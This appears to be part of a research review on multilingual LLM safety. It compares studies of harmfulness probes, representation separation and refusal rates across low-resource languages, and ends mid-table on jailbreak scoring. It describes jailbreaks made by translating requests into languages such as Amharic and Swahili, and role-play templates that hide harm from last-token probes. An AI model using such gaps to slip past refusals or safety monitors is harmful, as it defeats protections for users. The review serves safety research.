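Oppong and colleagues' results in four African languages fit neither a simple loss of separation nor a simple shift in scores. They built their dataset, LoDNA, by translating Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers, all co-authors of the paper, corrected the output of Google Translate and then rewrote each literal translation to suit local usage and culture. If models fail only on the localised version, the cause is probably cultural phrasing, since a more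 basic problem would make them fail on the literal translation too.

The team measured how much of the English signal remains at layer 16 by computing the retained component. This is the distance between a language's harmful and safe prompts along the English direction, as a percentage of the same distance for English prompts. For Swahili in Llama, the two dot products in the formula are 4.73 and 17.32, which gives 27%. A negative value means harmful prompts score lower than safe ones along the English direction. The table gives the percentages for literal translations, followed by those for localised prompts.

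| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Swahili in Llama is the only combination above 10%, and half of the values for literal translations are negative. Localising the prompts changed these values by at most about three percentage points. The literal translations had already lost nearly all of the English signal, so cultural phrasing can't be the main problem.

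A constant shift in scores can't explain these results, because it doesn't affect the retained component. Lowering a threshold along the English direction wouldn't help much if harmful and safe prompts have almost the same average score along it, or if harmful prompts score lower.

Harmful and safe prompts could be far apart along another direction, so the results don't show that they overlap. In two-dimensional plots, the prompts in Twi, Hausa and Amharic mostly formed compact clusters by language, away from the harmful English prompts. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm in a largely language-specific way and don't connect it to the mechanism that produces refusals in English. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel directions in languages with more safety training.

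Training a separate probe in each African language would test this conclusion, but Oppong and colleagues trained theirs only on English. The Minionese results for Swahili offer some support, since a probe trained on Swahili succeeded where the best shared direction failed. But the two studies' results for Swahili in Llama conflict. Swahili retained far more of the English signal than any other language in LoDNA, yet its margin in Minionese was near zero.

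### Literal and localised prompts

In each language, the vectors for literal and localised prompts were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't route them to a refusal. One simpler explanation is that some localised prompts barely differ from the literal ones. In a Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the only change was from *bandia* to *feki*, both of which mean "fake".

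Both vectors also start from the same average for safe prompts, so anything that distinguishes the Do-Not-Answer questions from the safe prompts, such as topic or length, appears in both and makes them more alike. Suppose the literal vector is (1, 3), where the first number comes from harm and the second from differences in topic and style. If localisation removed the harm component entirely, the vector would be (0, 3), and its cosine similarity with the literal vector would still be 0.95.

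The models' answers don't clearly show that they understood the requests either. Native speakers found that Qwen replied to one Twi prompt in French, guessing that the language was Wolof, and that Mistral answered an Amharic prompt with strings that weren't real words. The paper's main example of understanding without refusal is a Swahili request to Mistral for help finding a buyer for stolen goods. The main text describes the reply as coherent compliance, but the annotators noted that the model failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

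Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to begin with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. The average was about 1% for both kinds of prompt, so they infer that the models almost never refuse. But this measure misses refusals that are phrased differently. Its average across the models is 0.2% for Swahili, while Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts.

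### Different safe prompts in each language

The most serious weakness of the LoDNA comparison is that the source of the safe prompts varies by language. The English prompts come from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi prompts from a set of parallel English and Twi texts, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from multilingual instruction data. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore reflects the choice of dataset as well as harmfulness.

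This could produce a low retained component even if a model represented harm identically in two languages. Suppose harm moves the hidden state by 1 unit along the first dimension in both English and Twi, and the differences between datasets move it by 3 units along the second dimension in English and the third dimension in Twi. The English vector is then (1, 3, 0) and the Twi vector is (1, 0, 3). Their dot product is 1, and the English vector's dot product with itself is 10, so the retained component is 10%.

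A comparison with the results of Aziz and colleagues suggests that this matters in practice. Both teams tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B, at neighbouring layers and at the last input token. In LoDNA, literal translations of harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones along the English direction, which would normally put the AUROC at or below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs far above 0.5 along a direction from ten high-resource languages. They translated the same harmless prompts into every language, so differences between datasets could not affect their results in the same way. But those prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, and Balani and Panda found that separation in low-resource languages drops sharply when harmful and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart.

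## Whether the result depends on the harmless prompts used

How well a probe separates the same harmful prompts from harmless ones can depend on which harmless prompts researchers use. Balani and Panda argue that this explains why Aziz and colleagues found high AUROCs in low-resource languages. They report that an English-trained probe still works in French but largely fails in Amharic when the harmful and harmless prompts use similar words.

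### Easy and hard prompts in nine languages

Balani and Panda ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B with an easy and a hard set of prompts. The easy set combines 200 harmful prompts from AdvBench with 250 instructions from Alpaca. The hard set is XSTest, which has the same numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. They translated both sets into nine languages with a small version of the translation model NLLB-200. The table gives the AUROCs of the English-trained probes.

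| Language | Tier | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | High | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | High | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | High | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | Medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | Medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
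| Hindi | Medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | Low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | Low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | Low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy prompts, the probe is almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every language except Amharic in both models and Telugu in Aya, though the abstract gives this figure for all languages. Using hard prompts instead lowers the average AUROC in Qwen by 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The drops in Aya are similar, at 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

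On the hard prompts, if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the averages would catch 96% of the harmful prompts in French and wrongly flag 4% of the harmless ones. In Swahili it would catch 71% and wrongly flag 29%, and in Amharic 54% and 46%, which is barely better than chance. On the easy prompts, the same calculation for Amharic gives 92% and 8%.

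Balani and Panda report 95% confidence intervals for the probe's AUROC on Qwen for the three low-resource languages: 0.725 to 0.843 for Swahili, 0.666 to 0.899 for Telugu and 0.496 to 0.601 for Amharic. The Amharic interval includes 0.5, so the probe may do no better than guessing in that language. The Telugu interval is suspiciously wide. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, it should extend at most about 0.06 on either side, so it may be based on fewer prompts or contain a mistake. All three intervals lie well below the AUROCs for the high-resource languages.

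### Clues other than harm

Prompt length alone gives an AUROC of 0.69 on the easy prompts and 0.53 on the hard ones, so it can't explain an AUROC near 1, but other clues might. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that final punctuation is one such clue. In the versions of the datasets used in that paper, every harmful prompt from AdvBench ended with a punctuation mark, usually a full stop, and almost no harmless prompt from Alpaca did. A classifier using only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99.

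Llorente-Saguer removed the closing punctuation before training any probes. Balani and Panda report a check for length but not for punctuation. Translation software usually keeps a full stop or replaces it with the local equivalent, so if Balani and Panda's copy of AdvBench had the same full stops, a probe could transfer to Amharic partly by detecting how the prompt ends.

Differences in vocabulary can also separate some harmful prompts from harmless ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested two classifiers that use no language model and only count words or short strings of characters. Trained on broad collections of English prompts, they separated AdvBench from the safe prompts in XSTest with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each pair on the same topic, their AUROCs were only 0.535 and 0.567.

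A near-perfect AUROC in English doesn't show that a model encodes whether a request is harmful. Across languages, it shows a little more than Balani and Panda allow. A classifier that counts English words would be useless on Amharic text, which shares neither words nor script with English. If a probe trained on English reaches 0.977 in Amharic by using vocabulary, the model must represent Amharic words about weapons or hacking much as it represents English ones. Unless the probe relied mainly on punctuation or length, the easy test shows that the model encodes dangerous topics in Amharic.

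The high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues report for low-resource languages may also reflect differences in topic rather than harmfulness, since their harmless prompts also come from Alpaca, whose everyday instructions rarely mention bombs. Recognising the topic would be enough for their repair to raise refusals, but the repaired model might then refuse a student who asks in Amharic how a historical bombing happened.

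### Matched prompts

*XSTest* created each of its unsafe prompts by changing a safe prompt as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe prompts are therefore not a general collection of harmful requests. Most safe prompts have their own unsafe counterpart, but in the discrimination and privacy categories, each unsafe prompt is paired with two safe ones.

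Balani and Panda wrongly describe the 200 contrast prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. If both groups of prompts were harmless, a probe would have no difference in harm to detect, and an AUROC of 0.997 in English would be hard to explain. They probably used the right labels and made the mistake only in the description.

The mistake obscures what their test varies, because they present the test as a change of harmless prompts. In English, using XSTest's safe prompts doesn't by itself make harmful and harmless prompts difficult to separate. Schwarz's probes on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters separated AdvBench prompts from these safe prompts with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. Llorente-Saguer's probes averaged 0.998 for the same comparison across 12 small models, and at least 0.975 when the harmful prompts came from two other collections.

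The task became hard only when the harmful prompts matched the harmless ones too. On Schwarz's 70 pairs, the same probes had AUROCs between 0.70 (Llama-3.1-8B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5-32B), with 0.81 for Qwen2.5-7B. They still ranked the harmful request above its harmless counterpart in 83% to 93% of the pairs. But scores varied so much across topics that a harmless question about a dangerous topic could outscore a harmful request about a milder one. At a threshold that flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, the probes flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

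Balani and Panda also cite Llorente-Saguer for the claim that easy prompts inflate AUROC, but the figures they quote don't show this. The figures are for ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones. That is a good reason to report detection at a low false-alarm rate as well as AUROC, but it isn't evidence that probes fail on XSTest, where Llorente-Saguer's own probes did very well.

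### What else changed between the two tests

Balani and Panda's two conditions differ in their harmless prompts, harmful prompts, probe training data and layer, although they write that the conditions differ only in how wording relates to meaning. In the easy condition, the probe learns to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, and in the hard condition it learns to separate the two halves of XSTest. Because these are different probes, the drop for Amharic doesn't show how the easy probe would handle hard prompts, or how the hard probe would handle easy ones.

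A fairer comparison would train both English probes at the same layers and test each on both sets of prompts. If the hard probe separated the easy Amharic prompts well but failed on the hard ones, the matched prompts would explain the failure. If it failed on both, the pattern it learned in English would not have carried over to Amharic at all.

The layer could matter too. For the hard prompts in Qwen, Balani and Panda use layer 23, four layers after the one where Yang and colleagues found that the model represents meaning most similarly across languages. An English probe might therefore transfer better a few layers earlier. But the choice of layer is less likely to explain the whole drop, because the drops in Aya are almost as large. In Aya, the probe for the hard prompts uses layer 20 of 32, about 62% of the way through the network, which is within the range where Yang and colleagues found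 the most similar representations in seven other models.

Outside English, the test prompts are translations of the 450 prompts the probe was trained on. If a model represents a French sentence almost exactly like its English original, the probe can classify the translation correctly just because it was trained on the original with its label. This gives an advantage to languages that the model represents similarly to English. The advantage is probably small, because the probe did nearly as well on English prompts left out of training. Testing on translations of prompts left out of training would remove the doubt.

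### Translation quality as a rival explanation

As with the paired prompts in Minionese, bad translations could erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest, even if the models understood Amharic perfectly.

To check this, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English with the same software and compared them with the originals using chrF. This score runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the proportion of short character strings the two texts share. The table lists the scores alongside the drop in Qwen's AUROC from easy to hard prompts.

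| Language | chrF | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 76.6 | 0.010 |
| French | 72.8 | 0.007 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 0.069 |
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.035 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.204 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.416 |

Across the nine languages, lower scores go with larger drops (a correlation of −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation weakens to −0.46 and is no longer statistically significant.

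Translation scores for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese are within about one point of each other, but Telugu's AUROC drops five times as much as Arabic's and 11 times as much as Vietnamese's. Swahili and Mandarin also have similar translation scores, but the drop in Swahili is six times as large, which Balani and Panda don't discuss.

Balani and Panda also calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing what a third can predict about each. If t is the resource tier, d the drop in AUROC and c the chrF score, then

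r(t, d | c) = (r_td − r_tc × r_cd) / √((1 − r_tc²)(1 − r_cd²))

Numbering the tiers 1 to 3 from high to low gives correlations of 0.81 between tier and drop, −0.58 between tier and chrF, and −0.75 between chrF and drop. The partial correlation is then

(0.81 − 0.58 × 0.75) / √((1 − 0.58²)(1 − 0.75²)) = 0.70

which matches the paper's figure for Qwen. The figure for Aya is 0.71. Lower-resource languages therefore lose more separation than their translation scores would predict.

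The statistical support is a little weaker than the paper suggests. Its p-value of 0.038 for Qwen is for an ordinary correlation among nine languages. Controlling for a third variable uses up one degree of freedom, which raises the p-value to about 0.056 for Qwen and from 0.032 to about 0.049 for Aya. But the result doesn't depend on the badly translated Amharic prompts, since leaving out Amharic raises the partial correlation for Qwen to about 0.86.

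A bigger problem is that chrF can miss the errors that matter most here. If software mistranslates the one word that makes a prompt harmful, the rest of the sentence still matches the original, so the score barely falls. Translating back can even hide a mistake. *XSTest* includes prompts that use double meanings and figures of speech, such as asking where to buy a can of coke or how to kill time at an airport. If the software translates "kill time" word for word into Telugu, the result may be nonsense or sound violent to a Telugu speaker. Translating it back word for word would restore the English phrase and produce a perfect score.

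Other prompts are harmless only because of a name they contain. Asking for James Bond's social security number is harmless because Bond is fictional, and asking how to build a weapon is harmless when the weapon is in Minecraft. A model may not recognise these names in Amharic script, and would then miss what makes the request harmless, even if it understood everything else. That would still be a failure of the model, but one of general knowledge.

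Oppong and colleagues found that the English signal almost disappeared for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B. This can't be due to bad translation, because native speakers had corrected the prompts. But it supports Balani and Panda only weakly, because the safe prompts in LoDNA differed between languages.

Translation probably explains some of the drop, especially in Amharic, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The best check would be to have native speakers label the translated prompts as harmful or harmless without seeing the English, because a model can't be expected to separate prompts that native speakers can't tell apart.

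### When an English probe fails

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. But a transfer probe, which is trained in one language and tested in another, can also fail because the model separates harmful from harmless prompts along a different direction in the second language.

Schwarz's probes performed poorly on the 70 matched English pairs after training on broader prompts. When Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 in the three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The hidden states therefore already contained information that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, though some of it may not concern harm. Classifiers trained the same way on the text alone reached 0.91 to 0.96, so differences in wording were enough to separate most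 of the prompts.

Llorente-Saguer found the other example in Gemma-3-1B. A harmfulness direction computed from the pretrained version worked less well in the chat version, where it had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught only 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A direction computed from the chat version caught 75% at the same rate. Alignment training had rotated the direction by 73° without removing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The direction could also differ between languages in this way, although AUROC fell far less here, from 0.98 to 0.92, than it did in Amharic.

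Balani and Panda read the last token, which may also be the wrong one to use. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. The probes caught more than 99% of AdvBench prompts but also flagged 23% to 36% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Schwarz's probes flagged almost none of those safe prompts, probably because the training prompts and thresholds were different.

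Doda then placed harmful requests inside English jailbreak templates, such as role-plays. Detection fell from about 95% to between 64% and 87%, depending on the model. In the missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe always detected harm at the request's tokens, but the signal had faded by the last token of the prompt.

Flagging every prompt that has a high score anywhere doesn't solve the problem, because every safe prompt in XSTest had one. Doda had more success with a statistical model of how hidden states change from token to token in harmful and harmless prompts. It caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, but also flagged 6% to 15% of the safe prompts. A similar fading could lower AUROCs in Telugu or Amharic, where tokenizers tend to split words into more pieces, but Doda tested only English.

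### Probes trained in the target language

Ifebi and colleagues ran the closest existing test, and their within-language probes cover two of the same models. Balani and Panda class only one of the languages tested, Swahili, as low-resource. The AUROC for Swahili was at least 0.85, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for the English probes on hard prompts. Alpaca's different style can't explain the result because the prompts were paired.

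This suggests that the English probe misses some of the information about harm in Swahili. But the two tests differ in more than the probe's training language. In most Minionese pairs, alarming words still reveal which prompt is harmful, whereas XSTest includes such words in both harmful and harmless prompts. The Minionese pairs are harder to separate than AdvBench and Alpaca but easier than XSTest, so a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.85 on them and a much lower one on XSTest.

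No such comparison exists for Amharic or Telugu, because Ifebi and colleagues tested neither. Their near-chance results for Yoruba and Zulu do not confirm the collapse in Amharic, because those results appear only in the late layers and Balani and Panda did not test either language.

As a follow-up, Balani and Panda propose adding the English harmfulness direction to the hidden states to see whether this restores the separation in low-resource languages. This kind of steering can show whether the direction affects refusals, but it is a poor test of separation, because adding the same vector to every prompt leaves the AUROC at that layer unchanged. Any improvement would have to come from how later layers process the altered states.

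A better experiment would train a second probe in each target language on the XSTest prompts, after native speakers had corrected the translations and confirmed the labels. It would keep matched prompts in the same fold and test both probes on the same held-out prompts, at every layer and at the last token of both the instruction and the template. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the result comes from wording. There should be enough prompts, since 450 were enough for an AUROC of 0.997 in English.

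If the Amharic probe succeeded where the English one failed, the model would encode harm differently in Amharic than in English, and moving a threshold along the English direction would not help much. If both probes failed on prompts that Amharic speakers could easily sort, that would be strong evidence that the model does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic in Amharic.

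## Whether the separation gap predicts jailbreak success

If weak separation causes jailbreaks, a model should answer more harmful prompts in languages where its hidden states separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. Testing this requires measuring both separation and attack success rate in enough languages to compare.

### Silhouette scores and compliance in five languages

Wang and colleagues published silhouette scores and compliance rates for English, German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. The correlations in the table below are calculated from those figures and don't appear in the paper. A correlation of −1 means compliance rises in a straight line as the silhouette score falls, and 0 means no linear relationship. The weak-separation view predicts values close to −1.

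| Model | All five languages | Without Yoruba | All five, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.64 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.92 | −1.00 |

Gemma fits the prediction, but Llama and Qwen fit it only if Yoruba is left out. With only five languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with four it has to be stronger than ±0.95. Only Gemma's correlation of −0.94 is significant. Llama's correlation is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, so a strong relationship can't be ruled out.

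The correlations without Yoruba are especially fragile. Llama's −0.64 depends entirely on English, which has by far the highest silhouette score and the lowest compliance. Without English, the correlation across German, Thai and Chinese is +0.66, the opposite sign from the prediction. In Gemma, the four remaining languages differ by only 0.03 in silhouette score and four percentage points in compliance.

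The choice of judge doesn't explain the pattern. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in the same five languages with a different judge. Correlating their refusal rates with the same silhouette scores gives −0.13 for Llama, 0.00 for Qwen and −0.97 for Gemma.

Ivanova's results for Qwen2.5-14B appear to support the weak-separation view much more strongly, with a correlation of −0.91 between silhouette score and compliance across English, Belarusian, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik. Yoruba's silhouette score is 24% of the English score in Qwen2.5-14B but 74% in Qwen2.5-7B, although the two models comply with harmful Yoruba prompts at fairly similar rates (62% and 74%, respectively). Whether the silhouette score seems to predict compliance therefore depends heavily on Yoruba's score.

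The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the layer and token for their effect on refusal. Some correlation with compliance should therefore appear even if the model recognises harm equally well in every language, which makes its absence in Llama and Qwen more surprising.

### Why Yoruba doesn't fit

In Llama, the silhouette score is 0.317 for Yoruba and 0.218 for German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Yoruba's compact clusters.

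This is possible because the silhouette score depends on the ratio of two distances, not on their size. Suppose a typical German prompt is 7.8 units from the others in its group and 10 units from the other group. Its score is (10 − 7.8) / 10, or 0.22. If the distances for a typical Yoruba prompt are 2.04 and 3, its score is 0.32. The Yoruba groups are much closer together, but they score higher because they are more compact relative to the distance between them.

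Refusal probably depends on the size of the distances. In the made-up example, English harmful prompts average 10 and harmless prompts average 2, each group has a standard deviation of 2, and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6. If a Language C has averages of 3 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap and the spread are both a quarter of the English ones, so the AUROC is still 0.998. But the threshold is six standard deviations above the average harmful prompt in Language C, so the model refuses almost no prompts in that language.

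If Yoruba is like Language C, the explanation gives little support to the weak-separation view. Harmful and harmless prompts in Language C are as far apart, relative to their spread, as they are in English, and lowering the threshold to 2 would make the model refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues describe this kind of failure.

Another possibility is that Llama may separate the Yoruba AdvBench and Alpaca prompts by topic and style rather than by harm, while capturing little of the harmful requests' meaning. Repeating the measurement with harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts matched for topic and style would help settle this.

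### A transfer probe as the predictor

The relationship looks much stronger with a different measure of separation. Balani and Panda tested a probe trained on English on matched prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and Aziz and colleagues measured the same model's refusals. The two studies share eight languages.

| Language | Probe AUROC on hard prompts | Harmful prompts not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.997 | 10.5 |
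| French | 0.993 | 14.9 |
| Spanish | 0.990 | 14.3 |
| Mandarin | 0.964 | 18.7 |
| Arabic | 0.961 | 17.5 |
| Hindi | 0.931 | 33.7 |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 77.1 |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 95.6 |

The correlation between the separation gap and jailbreak success is −0.96, or −0.94 without Swahili and Amharic. The two studies used different prompts, so a few odd prompts can't have produced it. The separation gap predicts jailbreak success better in this comparison than in any other available one.

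Still, any measure that gets worse as training text gets scarcer would give a similar result. Resource tier alone, numbered from 1 to 3, has a correlation of 0.91 with the share of harmful prompts that Qwen didn't refuse. Eight languages are too few to show that the probe adds anything beyond the tier. The comparison also covers only one model and leaves out Yoruba.

A correlation also ignores how large the differences are. On the easy prompts, the same kind of probe had an AUROC between 0.977 and 1.000 in all eight languages, but the correlation with unrefused prompts is still −0.93. A drop of 0.023 in AUROC can hardly explain why Qwen refuses 90% of harmful prompts in English but 4% in Amharic.

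### The spatial margin

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, the ICML paper that attributes jailbreaks to weak separation, uses another measure. It treats the harmless prompts as a manifold, roughly the region they occupy in the space of hidden states. The spatial margin is the distance from harmful prompts to this manifold, and the spatial margin gap is the difference between the margins in English and another language.

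According to the abstract, harmful prompts lie significantly closer to harmless ones in other languages than in English, and the size of the gap correlates strongly with attack success. The abstract gives neither the coefficient nor the number of languages covered, so the correlation is hard to compare with the figures above.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models in which silhouette scores don't correlate with compliance. The choice of measure may account for the difference. If the margin is a distance that isn't divided by the spread of the prompts, Language C would have a small margin despite its good AUROC, and Yoruba would no longer be an exception.

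The paper also uses the gap in a training method, Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization (SMO). The training signal is each example's gap between English and the target language, so a harmful Swahili prompt that has lost most of its English margin would presumably get a larger correction than one that has kept it. SMO is meant to leave the model's performance in English, the reference language, unchanged.

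After training, attack success in low-resource languages fell to near zero, and often to exactly zero, while general multilingual performance remained strong.

### What the training result proves

SMO's results are better evidence than a correlation that separation affects jailbreak success, because the researchers increased the separation and then saw attack success fall. But training changes many things in a model at once, and a larger margin can make a model refuse more even if poor separation wasn't why the attacks had worked.

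Training a model to separate harmful from harmless prompts can also fix failures caused by low scores. In the made-up example, language A has an average score of 5 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the model refuses only 31% of harmful prompts. If training widens the gap from 6 to the English value of 8 without changing the harmless scores, the harmful average rises to 7 and the model refuses 69% of harmful prompts, although the AUROC barely changes.

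In Language B, where the averages are 5 and 4, the same training would move the harmful average to 12. The model would then refuse nearly all harmful prompts, and here the training would have added separation that was missing. Attack success would fall in both languages, so we can't tell from the drop alone which kind of failure each language had before training.

Methods that train on other signals also reduce attack success. With LASA, Yang and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate from 24.7% to 2.8%. In Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the rate after training was between 3% and 4%. If several kinds of training work about equally well, the success of any one of them is weak evidence of why the attacks originally worked.

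Researchers could make the SMO experiment more informative by training a separate probe in each low-resource language before applying SMO. If the probes already separated matched prompts well, SMO couldn't have worked by supplying missing information about harm. Researchers could also train only the layers before the point where they measure the margin and freeze the rest. If refusals then returned, the later layers must already have been able to produce them when given better input.

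As with LASA, the refusal rate for harmless prompts matters too, because some of the improvement could come from refusing too much.

### The reward gap

A rival predictor comes from the model's output instead of its hidden states. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, compared how likely a model is to produce a safe answer and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. For a prompt x, a safe answer y_s and an unsafe answer y_u, the reward gap is

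RG = (1/|y_s|) log P(y_s | x) − (1/|y_u|) log P(y_u | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length matters because every extra token makes an answer less likely as a whole, and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. Without this step, a refusal could look more likely just because it is short.

The team took 100 prompts with paired answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of safety questions, and translated them into five languages with Google Translate. The table gives the reward gap, then the attack success rate in per cent.

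| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 / 9 | 2.32 / 0 | 1.87 / 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 / 22 | 0.69 / 9 | 1.81 / 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 / 15 | 0.76 / 4 | 0.78 / 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 / 50 | 0.44 / 14 | 0.69 / 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 / 55 | 0.42 / 24 | 0.14 / 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 / 57 | 0.41 / 26 | 0.20 / 98 |

The gap is a difference of logarithms, so Llama's gap of 1.58 in English means that the tokens of the safe answer are on average e^1.58, or about 4.9, times as likely as those of the unsafe one. In Bengali the factor is only 1.04, so the two are almost equally likely.

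The correlation between reward gap and attack success, calculated from this table, is −0.81 for Llama, −0.73 for Gemma and −0.80 for Qwen. With six languages, all three fall just short of statistical significance, but ranking the languages by reward gap almost perfectly reverses their ranking by attack success, with rank correlations of −0.94, −1.00 and −0.89. The result doesn't depend on English, since excluding it strengthens the correlations for Llama and Gemma to about −0.91 and −0.90 and barely changes Qwen's, at −0.79.

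The same paper also reports attack success on a different set of prompts, MultiJail, in these six languages. Attack success tends to be lower in languages with larger reward gaps on PKU-SafeRLHF, with a correlation of −0.69 in Llama and −0.74 in Gemma.

The reward gap and the silhouette score can't be compared directly as predictors, because the two sets of languages share only English and Chinese. In those two languages, the reward gap matches Qwen's refusal rates better. Qwen refuses harmful prompts almost as reliably in Chinese as in English, and its reward gap is nearly the same in both. The silhouette score for Chinese, however, is about half the English one and the lowest of Wang and colleagues' five languages.

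Although the reward gap predicts jailbreak success better, it doesn't necessarily explain it better, because it measures how much the model prefers a safe answer, which is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to predict. The gap would be small in Swahili whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it but didn't act on it. It also isn't comparable between models. Qwen's gap in Swahili is larger than Llama's (0.20 versus 0.05), yet attacks succeeded more often on Qwen (98% versus 57%).

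Zhao, Hu and colleagues built a training method on the reward gap too. Multilingual reward gaP Optimization (MPO) trains the model until its gap in each target language, multiplied by a constant β, matches the original English gap. A second term keeps the English hidden states close to where they were:

loss = (β × RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h_English − h_original‖²

The method used 700 preference pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. The next table compares it on Llama with two standard methods that used the same pairs. The figures are percentages of MultiJail prompts for which the attack succeeded.

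| Training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 20.3 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| SimPO | 9.2 | 8.3 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

MPO did best in all four languages, though its training objective does not include separating harmful from harmless prompts. It may have separated them anyway, just as SMO may have changed the reward gap. Gemma was much safer to begin with and improved less, with its jailbreak success rate in Bengali falling only from 20.3% to 16.5%.

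SimPO also trains the model to widen the length-adjusted reward gap, but without an English target. It made the Swahili results slightly worse. Either the wider gap didn't carry over to new Swahili prompts, or widening it wasn't enough to produce refusals. The team attributes the decline to noisy translations in the training data, which methods like SimPO follow more closely.

### What counts as a successful attack

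Every correlation so far depends on the attack success rate, which varies widely between studies of the same model and language. For Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a rate of at most 10.7%, while Aziz and colleagues' refusal rate implies 61%. Zhao, Hu and colleagues got 38% and Yang and colleagues got 46%, although both groups used the MultiJail prompts.

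Judges also disagree outside the low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues found that Llama complied with 29% of PolyRefuse prompts in Korean. Aziz and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 50%, or about 5% with PolyGuard as the judge. In German, Wang and colleagues report 3.5% and Aziz and colleagues report 18.7%. A correlation across five languages can't be very stable if changing the judge can move the rate for one of them by 45 points.

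*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) provides the clearest demonstration. It scored attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 in three ways. The first counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, and the third uses Qwen3 to evaluate the answer. The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks that translate the request into a low-resource language.

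| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 92 | 100 | 96 |
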